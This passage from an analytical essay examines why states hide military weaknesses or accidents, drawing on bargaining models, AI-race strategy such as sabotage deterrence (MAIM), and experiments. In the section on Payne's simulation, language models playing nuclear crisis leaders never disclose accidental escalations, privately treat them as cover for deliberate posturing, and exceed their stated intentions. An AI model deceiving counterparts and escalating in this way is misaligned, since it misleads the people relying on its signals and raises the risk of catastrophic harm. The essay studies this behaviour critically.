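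His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Both governments expected a direct American assault on occupied Kuwait to cause roughly 10,000 American casualties, and Iraq thought the United States would negotiate after several thousand. American planners had instead prepared an attack through the desert to the west, which they expected to cause 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. The United States could have shown Iraq that this attack was feasible. Civilians could buy the satellite navigation receivers needed for it, and Iraq could have driven a few vehicles across the desert to check the ground. But Iraq would then have moved its best troops to meet the attack.

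In the same model, a weak state has a military reason to hide an accident even when it expects no better terms from hiding it. In 1756 Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel for fear of a French invasion, although the French had no troop transports in the Channel ports. France took the Mediterranean island of Minorca instead. Similarly, a state that lost its landing ships in a fire would want to hide the loss so that its enemy kept forces guarding the beaches.

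### Fighting with one hand tied

A strong state can also weaken itself on purpose to show how strong it is. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, models a state that makes a final offer while deciding whether to reduce its own ability to fight. Stronger states choose larger handicaps, and their rivals are more likely to back down. Weak states don't copy the handicap because the rival still sometimes fights, and they would do too badly in a war after weakening themselves further.

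This works only if the handicap hurts a weak state more than a strong one. For example, it might cut a strong state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75 and a weak state's from 0.4 to 0.2. Reich notes that Slantchev's model requires the opposite. In that model, the rival's arming hurts a strong state more than a weak one, so the strong state has more to lose by attracting attention.

Reich's main example is from the American Civil War. After a series of Union defeats in the summer of 1862, Abraham Lincoln told his cabinet that he meant to free the slaves in Confederate territory. Secretary of State William Seward warned him that Britain and France, which were considering intervening on the Confederate side, would see this as a desperate attempt to start a slave uprising. Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam to issue the proclamation. Even then, British newspapers mocked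 it as "Lincoln's last card", and two British ministers renewed their calls for intervention.

The case shows that leaders worry about how a useful military measure will look. It is less clear that the delay worked as a signal. Britain and France could see that the Union was not freeing Confederate slaves, but they could not see that it had considered doing so and held back, because Lincoln raised the plan in a private cabinet meeting.

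A state weakened by an accident can still choose how to behave afterwards. If it openly withdraws a faulty system and keeps its demands unchanged, it shows some confidence that it can manage without the system. A weak state could also disguise the accident as restraint, for instance by saying that it is keeping a broken submarine in port to calm a dispute. This would work only if the rival believed that the submarine could sail.

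### Showing secret capabilities in peacetime

In a long peacetime rivalry, a state has more to gain from impressing its rival and its allies, and less immediate need for surprise, than in the crises and wars discussed so far. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019) studies clandestine capabilities, which are military abilities that depend on secrecy to work. Such a capability can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, but revealing it may make it useless. An enemy that learns its missiles can be disabled through a software flaw, for example, may fix the flaw.

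Their answer depends on whether the state could replace the capability and whether the rival could counter it. A state should hide something irreplaceable that the rival could cheaply defeat. It can afford to reveal something replaceable if the rival would be slow to respond. Besides the article, they give several examples from the Cold War in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017):

- In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make its boats quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability.
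- East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, which was meant to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep quiet.
- In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing Soviet procedures would have been slow and expensive.

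Green and Long also describe how a state can reveal a capability while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false information about how they did. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter the aircraft.

The examples fit the argument, but Green and Long chose them, and they infer most of the motives from the outcome. They say only that the cost of a Soviet response "may have been" why Reagan released the intercepts. Embarrassing Moscow over the deaths of civilians would have been reason enough, even if his government had never thought about countermeasures. The evidence for CANOPY WING and for the stealth deception also depends on claims by intelligence sources and former officials that are hard to check.

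A state can reveal one part of a capability and hide the rest, as the United States did with submarine hunting. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines in a war. Those statements revealed what the United States intended to do but not how well it could do it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends partial disclosure more generally. He thinks Green and Long's choice between concealing and revealing is less stark than it sounds, because a navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain range and keep the technical details secret. He adds that forces seldom get realistic practice with a weapon that their government keeps completely secret, so the weapon may perform badly in war.

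Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, raise a different drawback of revealing a capability, the risk that the technology will spread. Green and Long's two questions are about one rival and its countermeasures, but other countries can also learn from a successful demonstration that something is possible and worth the money. A state could judge correctly that its main rival has no defence and still regret the disclosure when a third country builds the same thing.

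States also reveal capabilities during crises. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use formal models and historical cases to identify three situations in which a state might reveal a secret weapon: as a substitute for direct military action, to lower the risk in a game of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The third makes the signal harder for rivals to interpret. A state that has secretly lost one system has a reason to unveil another, so a demonstration during a crisis could indicate a hidden loss.

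Green and Long's two questions can be adapted to weaknesses. A state loses little by admitting that a system has failed if it has a working substitute, or if its rival could not exploit the failure before engineers repair it. The fear of spreading the technology has no obvious equivalent for weaknesses, unless explaining the failure reveals how the system was built.

### When a rival doubts an admitted accident

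Suppose B announces that an accident has put some of its forces out of action. Slantchev does not discuss accidents, but if strong states sometimes gain by looking weak, A has to consider that B may have invented or exaggerated this one. A has most cause for suspicion when the accident would give it a reason not to prepare for an attack.

If A doubts B's admission of weakness, that can reduce what B loses in bargaining by making it. In the first set of numbers, A concedes 0.5 to a state it knows is weak and 0.66 to one it thinks is probably weak but might be strong. B would gain little by bluffing instead. A weak state that demanded 0.75 would expect only about 0.62, because it might end up fighting a prepared rival.

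The discount is larger when arming is expensive for A, because A would rather make a bigger concession than pay for precautions it may not need. If arming costs A 0.2 instead of 0.15, and A starts out at least 60 per cent sure that B is strong, B can get 0.74 with a modest demand.

But this depends on strong states pretending to be weak fairly often, and there is little evidence that they do. Korea is one disputed case, and it involved hiding an army rather than announcing a false accident. Slantchev warns against assuming that a state is weak because it has not shown strength, but concedes that it may be. If A has seldom met a faked accident, it will probably believe the announcement, and B will lose nearly as much by being honest as it would if A had no doubts.

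When B needs A to believe an admission, doubt makes the admission useless. B may want to explain that its submarine has gone silent because the radio failed, not because it is preparing to attack. Suppose A is 70 per cent sure that B is strong and thinks half of all strong states would tell the same story falsely. After the announcement, A is still 54 per cent sure, which is above the 40 per cent at which it arms. The announcement would keep A from arming only if fewer than about 29 per cent of strong states would lie. If all of them would, A's estimate would stay at 70 per cent.

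How far A believes the story depends on how much a state would lose by faking it. A government is unlikely to sink its own submarine to look weak, so a wreck is convincing evidence of at least that loss. But a government could announce a software fault and withdraw the claim a week later without losing anything, so an announcement that a military AI system has failed would be easy to doubt unless the state let outsiders examine the system.

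B can remove the doubt by offering proof, but it then loses the better terms the doubt brought. If inspectors confirm that the damage is real and serious, A no longer has to guard against a surprise and will concede only 0.5. So a state that mainly wants good terms has reason to admit an accident vaguely or not at all, while a state that fears being attacked by mistake may have to show the damage and accept a worse settlement.

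## What strategic writing on AI rivalry implies about hiding a setback

Writers on AI strategy mostly worry about a state becoming too strong. Since early 2025 several of them have applied the bargaining theory of war to a race between the United States and China for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They say little about what a government should do if its project fails. But they expect states to act on their beliefs about each other's progress, and news of a failure would change those beliefs.

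### Strength that satellites cannot count

A rival can use satellites to find a data centre and estimate its capacity, but not to learn which algorithms run there or how good an unreleased model is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that governments may watch computing power, chips and data centres while missing advances in algorithms, model designs and the efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will notice when a rival is close to superintelligence.

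Even a model's owner does not know some of what a rival wants to find out. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and people can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, in which case both sides would expect to win.

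*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which deals with AI agents rather than states, cites Fearon and traces bargaining failures to the incentive to keep information private. Smarter negotiators might not prevent these failures, because they would still have that incentive.

A setback is probably even harder to observe than progress, though none of these writers makes the comparison. A company usually releases a strong model eventually, but it can quietly abandon a weak one. Spies may still discover the failure. According to AI Frontiers, Western companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. If so, Beijing is more likely to learn of an American failure than Washington is to learn of a Chinese one, and the United States has less to gain from hiding a setback.

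### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner lasting dominance. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. An attacker could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could make the stand-off safer by discussing what would provoke an attack, building data centres in remote places and allowing inspections.

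Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, but under MAIM a state would strike first if it decided that another was getting too close. MAIM therefore depends heavily on how well each state can judge the other's progress. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

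Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would mount attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how steps that are each fairly plausible can be unlikely in combination.

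MIRI's essay argues that the proposed line probably couldn't be monitored, because AI systems take over research gradually and no single step clearly crosses it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspection, but a state would need the inspections first to know when to carry out the threat. The essay also argues that sabotage would probably delay projects rather than stop them, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit.

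Other critics worry more about escalation. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and set off sabotage by mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's project and be able to sabotage it. If companies learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

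Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also say that vague threats can deter, that small early attacks would show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate, and that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a project. Their first point seems right, but it makes the problem of hidden setbacks more general, because any state that fears a rival's AI would have to decide on poor evidence whether to attack, even if no state had adopted MAIM.

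Some analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, would rather rely on resilience. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines it with mutual restraint and assurances. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that being prepared for accidents could give a country a competitive advantage. A state that could easily absorb an AI failure would also have less reason to hide it, though none of these analysts draws that conclusion.

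### Would a nuclear-armed state attack?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and they think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres might do more, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless.

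They also give reasons why it might happen anyway. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

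Fearon joined this debate with an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They reply that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

If an attack is as unlikely as Rendall and colleagues suspect, a leading state has little to gain from making itself look less threatening. Admitting a failure in order to calm a rival makes sense only if the rival might otherwise attack.

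### A model of promised restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the leading state, in their case the United States, could reduce the risk of attack by a rival. The leader would have to convince its rival that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. This is a commitment problem because the leader would have to keep its promise even after it became strong enough to break it.

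In the paper's game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, while the rival knows only how likely each type is. The leader chooses a signal of size *m*. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by *c*. If the rival waits, the leader becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. If it does, an aggressive leader gains *V*, a restrained one gains nothing, and the rival loses *L*, which is greater than *c*. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0.

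Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 1, *V* is 5 and *L* is 10. One kind of signal is a public promise that the leader loses *m* by breaking, for example through damage to its reputation. If *m* is 6, even an aggressive leader would lose by exploiting its dominance, so both types make the promise and keep it, and the rival has no reason to attack. If *m* is 4, an aggressive leader would make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it for a net gain of 1. The promise therefore protects the rival only if *m* is at least *V*.

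The rival never learns which type it faces. Patell and Guest show that the promise cannot separate the two types in the basic game, because an aggressive leader would copy any promise that prevented a war. They find one exception, which requires the penalty to exceed *V* by at least *c* and an aggressive leader to dislike leaving its dominance unused at least as much as it dislikes war.

Paying up front works worse. A restrained leader would pay at most 1 to avoid a war in which it would lose 1. An aggressive leader would pay up to 6, because it would avoid the war and then gain 5 from dominance. An aggressive leader will therefore copy any payment a restrained leader can justify. Costs that come due later regardless of what the leader does have the same flaw. The leader could instead place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, but they would have to be worth at least *V*.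 That could be a huge amount, and a dominant state might care little about its reputation, so Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary promises would be enough.

They also consider a restrained leader that may turn aggressive before it becomes dominant. The rival should then wait only if the chance of this is no higher than *c*/*L*, or 10 per cent with these numbers. This assumes that an aggressive leader would exploit its position. If the penalty for doing so were larger than *V*, a change in the leader's intentions would make no difference.

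Patell and Guest are more hopeful outside the formal model, where the rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use that dominance to destroy others. A rival with such doubts needs less reassurance to hold back from war.

### If the leader is hiding a failure

A setback makes the leader less likely to achieve dominance. Patell and Guest's model can be adapted to this case, though they do not analyse it. Suppose every leader is aggressive, and the rival does not know whether the leader's project has failed.

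A leader whose project has failed would like to say so, because this might prevent a war. But here too the announcement would not be credible, because a leader whose project is going well would say the same thing to avoid the war and gain 5 later. Requiring a sacrifice to back up the announcement would not help either, since the leader with the failed project would give up at most 1 to be believed and the successful one would give up as much as 6. AI Frontiers similarly argues, without the mathematics, that a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

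A failure, unlike an intention, leaves evidence, so the leader could show inspectors the failed model and its training records. But this would prove only that one project had failed, and the rival would also want to know that no other project was succeeding. Patell and Guest explain that such assurances are difficult because inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres, and because the leader would worry about revealing how to build better AI.

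Engineers can also repair a failure. If *L* and *c* stay the same, the 10 per cent limit for leaders who turn aggressive applies here too, so the rival should hold off only if the project has no more than a 10 per cent chance of recovering and producing dominance before the rival has another opportunity to attack. A failed training run that the company could restart next month would do little to reassure the rival.

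### Who gains by admitting it

If the rival believes the admission, the effect depends on what failed. This too is an inference from the model. Using the same numbers, suppose the rival sees a 15 per cent chance that the leader will become dominant and exploit its position. The rival's expected loss from waiting is 1.5, which exceeds its loss of 1 from a war, so it attacks. If the leader proves that its main project has collapsed and the rival's estimate drops to 6 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.6 and the rival waits.

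Now suppose the rival's estimate starts at 8 per cent. It expects to lose 0.8 by waiting and 1 by attacking, so it does not plan to attack. The leader then admits to a failure that has also disabled the AI systems defending its military networks. The rival's estimate falls to 6 per cent, which lowers its expected loss from waiting to 0.6. But its expected loss from attacking falls to 0.5, so it attacks.

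An admission therefore calms a rival if it lowers the rival's expected loss from waiting by more than it lowers the expected loss from attacking. Admitting that a feared research project has collapsed would usually meet this condition. Admitting a disabling AI mishap, an accident that forces a state to withdraw or distrust an AI system its security depends on, often would not. A state that is far behind has even less reason to admit a failure, because its rival was never going to attack out of fear of its AI. The admission would only worsen the terms it could get in bargaining. A feared leader would also get worse terms, and has to weigh that against the lower risk of attack.

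A rival that no longer wants to attack may still speed up its own AI project. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. If the leader pauses, the state behind may race anyway because it sees a chance to overtake. But both states pause if they are afraid enough of losing control of the technology.

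Roussel and colleagues do not discuss admitted setbacks, but their results suggest that the kind of failure matters here too. A leader that admits its new model is merely disappointing tells its rival that the gap has narrowed, which gives the rival a reason to hurry. If the leader admits that its engineers lost control of a system, the rival may also conclude that racing is more dangerous than it thought.

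### Failures that look like sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise an attack. For the same reason, an innocent failure can look like an attack. MIRI's essay notes that developers might not notice sabotage immediately. It also describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects while both projects continued.

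The more common sabotage is, the more suspicious an ordinary accident looks. If a company has four accidental failures for every sabotaged one, an unexplained failure has a 20 per cent chance of being an attack. If sabotage becomes four times as common, the chance rises to 50 per cent. A government that relies on threats of covert sabotage should therefore expect its rival to blame it for some accidents.

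Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require a victim to identify its attacker, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur might be. That may be true of deterrence, but a victim deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether it was attacked and by whom. The rival can also mistake an accident for an attack. If it learns that a large American data centre has suddenly shut down, it may assume that a third country, or one of its own agencies acting without its leaders' knowledge, sabotaged it. It may then raise its own alert level in expectation of American retaliation, and American officials could take that as a sign of guilt.

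Both states would gain from knowing whether a setback was an accident or sabotage, so a state that has had an accident has a reason to talk even when it would prefer to hide its weakness. But the rival's answer may not settle the question, because it would deny sabotage whether or not it was responsible. It might even claim an attack that never happened. Delaney points out that China could weaken American confidence in a model simply by claiming to have planted a backdoor, a hidden way to control the system.

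The victim is better placed to explain the failure. Once its engineers find the fault, its government can tell the rival that the failure was an accident and that it blames no one. The rival might suspect a trick to make it lower its guard, but apart from such a trick, a state that believed it had been attacked would have little reason to excuse the attacker. The government can say this without revealing how badly the failure has weakened it or how long repairs will take.

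## Experiments on hidden strength and unreported accidents

Historians cannot rerun a crisis with both sides better informed, but researchers can test in the laboratory whether more information makes conflict less likely. They pay people to play a game that can end in conflict, change what the players know about each other, and count the conflicts.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested Fearon's proposed causes of war in experiments because they are hard to isolate in historical data. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting between the players.

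The second result does not rule out private information as a cause of war. If one player is about to become stronger, the other may already have enough reason to attack, so uncertainty may add little. The result also does not cover a stable balance of power, or show whether hiding a temporary weakness can prevent a war, as the commitment models imply. To test that, an experimenter would have to hide the coming shift in power from the player who would lose by it.

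In the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek writes that the aim is to test whether real decisions match the models' predictions. In another experiment on hidden strength, participants' decisions clearly did not match the predictions.

### A game in which everyone should fight

In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2009) gave each of two players a secret strength between 0 and 1. Each chose to fight or compromise. If either fought, the stronger player got 1 and the weaker got 0. If both compromised, each got a fixed amount, 0.5 in some versions and 0.39 in others.

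In theory, everyone should fight. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.5 and you expect your opponent to fight if their strength is above 0.6. Your choice matters only if they compromise, meaning their strength is below 0.6. With a strength of 0.4, you would beat two-thirds of such opponents, so fighting is worth about 0.67 to you. Anyone above 0.3 should fight. But then only players below 0.3 compromise, so anyone above 0.15 should fight, and repeating this reasoning lowers the threshold to zero.

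In their 2008 draft, Carrillo and Palfrey report that players fought only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. In some sessions, nearly a quarter of games ended with both players compromising. Players tended to fight when their strength was above a cut-off and compromise when it was below, but they set the cut-off somewhere in the middle of the range instead of near zero. They fought more when compromise paid less, and their behaviour changed little with practice.

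If both strengths were public, the stronger player would always do better by fighting. Hidden strength therefore seems to have reduced conflict, but Carrillo and Palfrey compare their results with a theoretical conflict rate of 100 per cent, not with games in which players could see each other's strength. Their game also has no bargaining range, or set of settlements that both players would prefer to fighting, because fighting destroys nothing and the players cannot offer each other different shares. Hidden strength therefore cannot keep them from finding such a settlement. Neither this experiment nor Quek's shows that hidden strength makes conflict more common.

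The compromise game is more useful as evidence of how people interpret each other's behaviour. The explanation that best fitted the results combined random mistakes with a tendency to overlook what an opponent's choice reveals about their strength. If governments share this tendency, rivals will learn less from a weak state's behaviour than the theory predicts, and the state can hide an accident for longer.

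This may not hold when proof is available. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues (1989), sellers could reveal the quality of their goods to buyers, much as the Confederates let Wilder count their guns. Carrillo and Palfrey describe the outcome as full revelation. People may find it easier to draw the right conclusion from a refusal to provide proof than from a willingness to compromise.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

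Unlike the compromise game, the simulated nuclear crisis in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) included accidents. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, played the leaders. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

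The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and State Beta had a much larger army. Payne wrote seven scenarios:

- a test of whether a state would stand by its allies
- a race for rare minerals
- a rising Alpha challenging a declining Beta
- a rising Beta challenging a declining Alpha
- fear of an imminent nuclear first strike
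- a threat to the government's survival
- a stand-off over a strategic territory

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

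Accidents could happen once a state announced that it was considering nuclear weapons or took a more escalatory step. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. An accident moved the chosen action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. The affected model was told that the escalation was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action. The model could explain the accident in a later public statement or leave it unexplained.

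Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Two of these accidents turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into strategic nuclear war. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

The simulation prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none said that an escalation was unintended. In their private reasoning, they sometimes treated an accident as an opportunity. Claude wrote that one "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and noted that its opponent did not know about the accident. GPT-5.2 thought its opponent might see it as unpredictable because of an accident. Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was.

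Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. When Claude once escalated by accident, GPT-5.2 attributed it to a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character when circumstances are responsible.

But some of this suspicion was reasonable. After another accident, Gemini noted that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is only about 1 in 450. Gemini may have misread the latest escalation, but Claude had almost certainly exceeded its signals on purpose, as Gemini suspected. A state that often does this will find it harder to get a real accident excused.

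### Why no model explained

Payne suggests that the models may have stayed silent because they judged that ambiguity served their interests, or because they did not have such messages in their repertoire.

The private reasoning supports the first explanation in some games. But Payne quotes only a few passages from about 780,000 words and does not say how often the models considered disclosure and rejected it. If the models expected to gain by frightening their opponents, they were usually wrong, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

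The models never chose any of their eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, which fits the second explanation. Admitting that an escalation was a mistake might be another conciliatory move that they didn't make. Payne suggests that the models may instead have thought any concession would ruin their reputation, in which case this finding would support the first explanation.

The instructions may also have encouraged silence about accidents. The alliance scenario included a warning that "backing down or appearing weak" would make allies reconsider their security commitments, and Alpha's profile described a leader who worried about looking weak. Payne argues that the Cold War setting did not determine the results, because the three models behaved very differently under the same profiles. But all three treated accidents alike, and the shared instructions could well be partly why.

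An experiment could separate Payne's two explanations by replacing the opponent with a simple program and telling the model how the program will respond. In half the games, the program would back down if the model explained an accident and retaliate if it did not. In the other half, the program would back down if the model stayed silent and press harder if the model explained. Within each half, some games would include "our last escalation was unintended" in a list of possible messages, while the rest would leave the model to think of that message itself.

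The most informative games would be those in which explaining benefits the model but the explanatory message is not on the list. A model that had kept quiet to gain an advantage should now explain. One that had not thought of explaining should stay silent until the message is added to the list, and then use it. Since a model might pick almost anything from a list, the list should also contain an equally prominent message that has no effect on the program.

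A third possibility is that the models expected their opponents not to believe a report of an accident, since a state that escalated on purpose could make the same claim. To test this, the experimenter could restore a real opponent and add a referee who confirms genuine accidents in some games. If models disclosed accidents more often with the referee, doubts about being believed would probably explain some of the failures to report them.

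This would take many more accidents than Payne had. Both accidents that led to strategic nuclear war came on the last turn of the game, when it was too late to explain, which leaves at most 44 chances to disclose. Even if these were all independent, finding no disclosures would be consistent with a true disclosure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

### An accident that leaves the state as strong as before

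The accidents in Payne's study were unintended escalations, not losses of strength. They made a state look more aggressive than it meant to. A state whose submarine floods instead has fewer forces than its rival thinks. Both states may want to stay silent. Admitting that an escalation was a mistake could calm the rival, but it would also reveal poor control over one's own forces. Admitting a loss would show the rival that it can demand more.

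The simulation could not have tested whether a model would hide a loss, because each turn it showed both models figures for the other side's conventional and nuclear forces, labelled as an intelligence assessment. To test this, Payne would have to reduce one state's forces and leave the figures its rival saw unchanged. He could then check whether the weakened state made the same demands as one at full strength, and whether it became more open about its loss when its rival already suspected one.

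### What students and language models can show

Laboratory experiments can show whether people behave differently when what they know changes, such as whether they bluff more often when strength is hidden. The subjects, often students, usually play anonymously and have no voters or generals to answer to. A player who hides a weakness is therefore probably not doing so out of embarrassment, which makes the bargaining motive easier to isolate. But for the same reason, these experiments reveal little about how much embarrassment matters to a real government.

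Games like these also treat each state as one person who knows its true strength, although real officials may hide an accident from their own leaders. The stakes are small too, and a player who gambles with a few dollars might be much more cautious with a city, or might try harder to hide a weakness that put the whole country at risk.

Language models can play through long crises that would be expensive to stage with people, and they leave a written record of their reasoning, but that record is not a reliable guide to why they chose an action. Payne had the models write their assessments before acting, but he acknowledges that their stated reasons may be rationalisations. The models have also learned from human writing, including the strategic literature on nuclear crises. When a model explains why seeming unpredictable would help, it may be repeating Thomas Schelling's theory rather than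 providing independent evidence for it.

Existing comparisons between models and people suggest caution. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The scenario's framing also strongly affected the models. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 per cent of its games with deadlines. A different deadline or a few reworded sentences might also change how often a model admits an accident.

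The silence of Payne's models is therefore weak evidence that a government would stay silent. It is better evidence of the advice a government might get from a similar AI system in a crisis. Defence ministries are already exploring such uses, according to Payne. After an accident, one of these models might not suggest telling the other side, so an official relying on it would have to raise that option.

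## Telling a bargaining motive from other motives: Soviet missiles and Iraq's missing weapons

Payne could read what his models wrote before each move. Historians of real governments usually start with only the fact that a state had a weakness and did not mention it. That silence could be a bargaining tactic, but it is equally consistent with a minister fearing for his job, an army keeping everything secret out of habit, or both governments wanting to stop a small fight from growing.

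Evidence helps to choose between two motives only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose a historian thinks bargaining and fear of blame at home are equally likely explanations for hiding a weakness. Silence towards the rival is almost certain under both, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Then the historian learns that officials also hid the weakness from their own president. If that happens in, say, 60 per cent of cases where officials fear blame and 10 per cent of cases where a government is bargaining, the odds are now six to one in favour of fear of blame.

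### What each motive should leave in the records

The most useful clues are who did not know about the weakness, when the secrecy loosened, and what leaders said to each other in private.

| Motive | Who does not know | When the secrecy loosens | What leaders say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better terms from a rival | The rival, while the state's own leaders do know | When the dispute ends or the rival finds out | What the rival would demand if it knew |
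| Fear of blame or overthrow at home | Superiors, colleagues or the public, even if the rival knows | When the people at risk lose office or feel safe | Who would take the blame, or who could use the news against them |
| Routine military secrecy | The rival and most of the state's own officials, about successes as well as failures | When the information stops being useful to an enemy | Where an enemy could strike |
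| Protecting intelligence sources | Anyone who could work out how the state knows | When the source is no longer in use | How a rival could trace the information |
| Avoiding pressure to escalate | The public, while the rival government often knows | When the danger of a wider war has passed | What voters or generals would demand |

A government can have several of these motives at once. Iran's statements about damage at Natanz and Soviet silence about lost submarines both fit more than one row. Timing is often the best way to tell the motives apart. If the rival has announced that it knows about the weakness and the government still denies it to its own newspapers, the denial is probably meant for someone at home.

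Private remarks can still mislead because leaders perform for their colleagues. Interviews given after a leader loses power can also mislead, since the leader has a reputation to protect.

A government may want to protect a source even after it no longer minds revealing what it learned from that source. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of a top-secret estimate, gives the number of Soviet launchers but still omits many of the lines on how analysts knew it. The same motive can lead a government to hide its own weakness. If it discovers a spy in a ministry, announcing the discovery might show the rival how it caught him.

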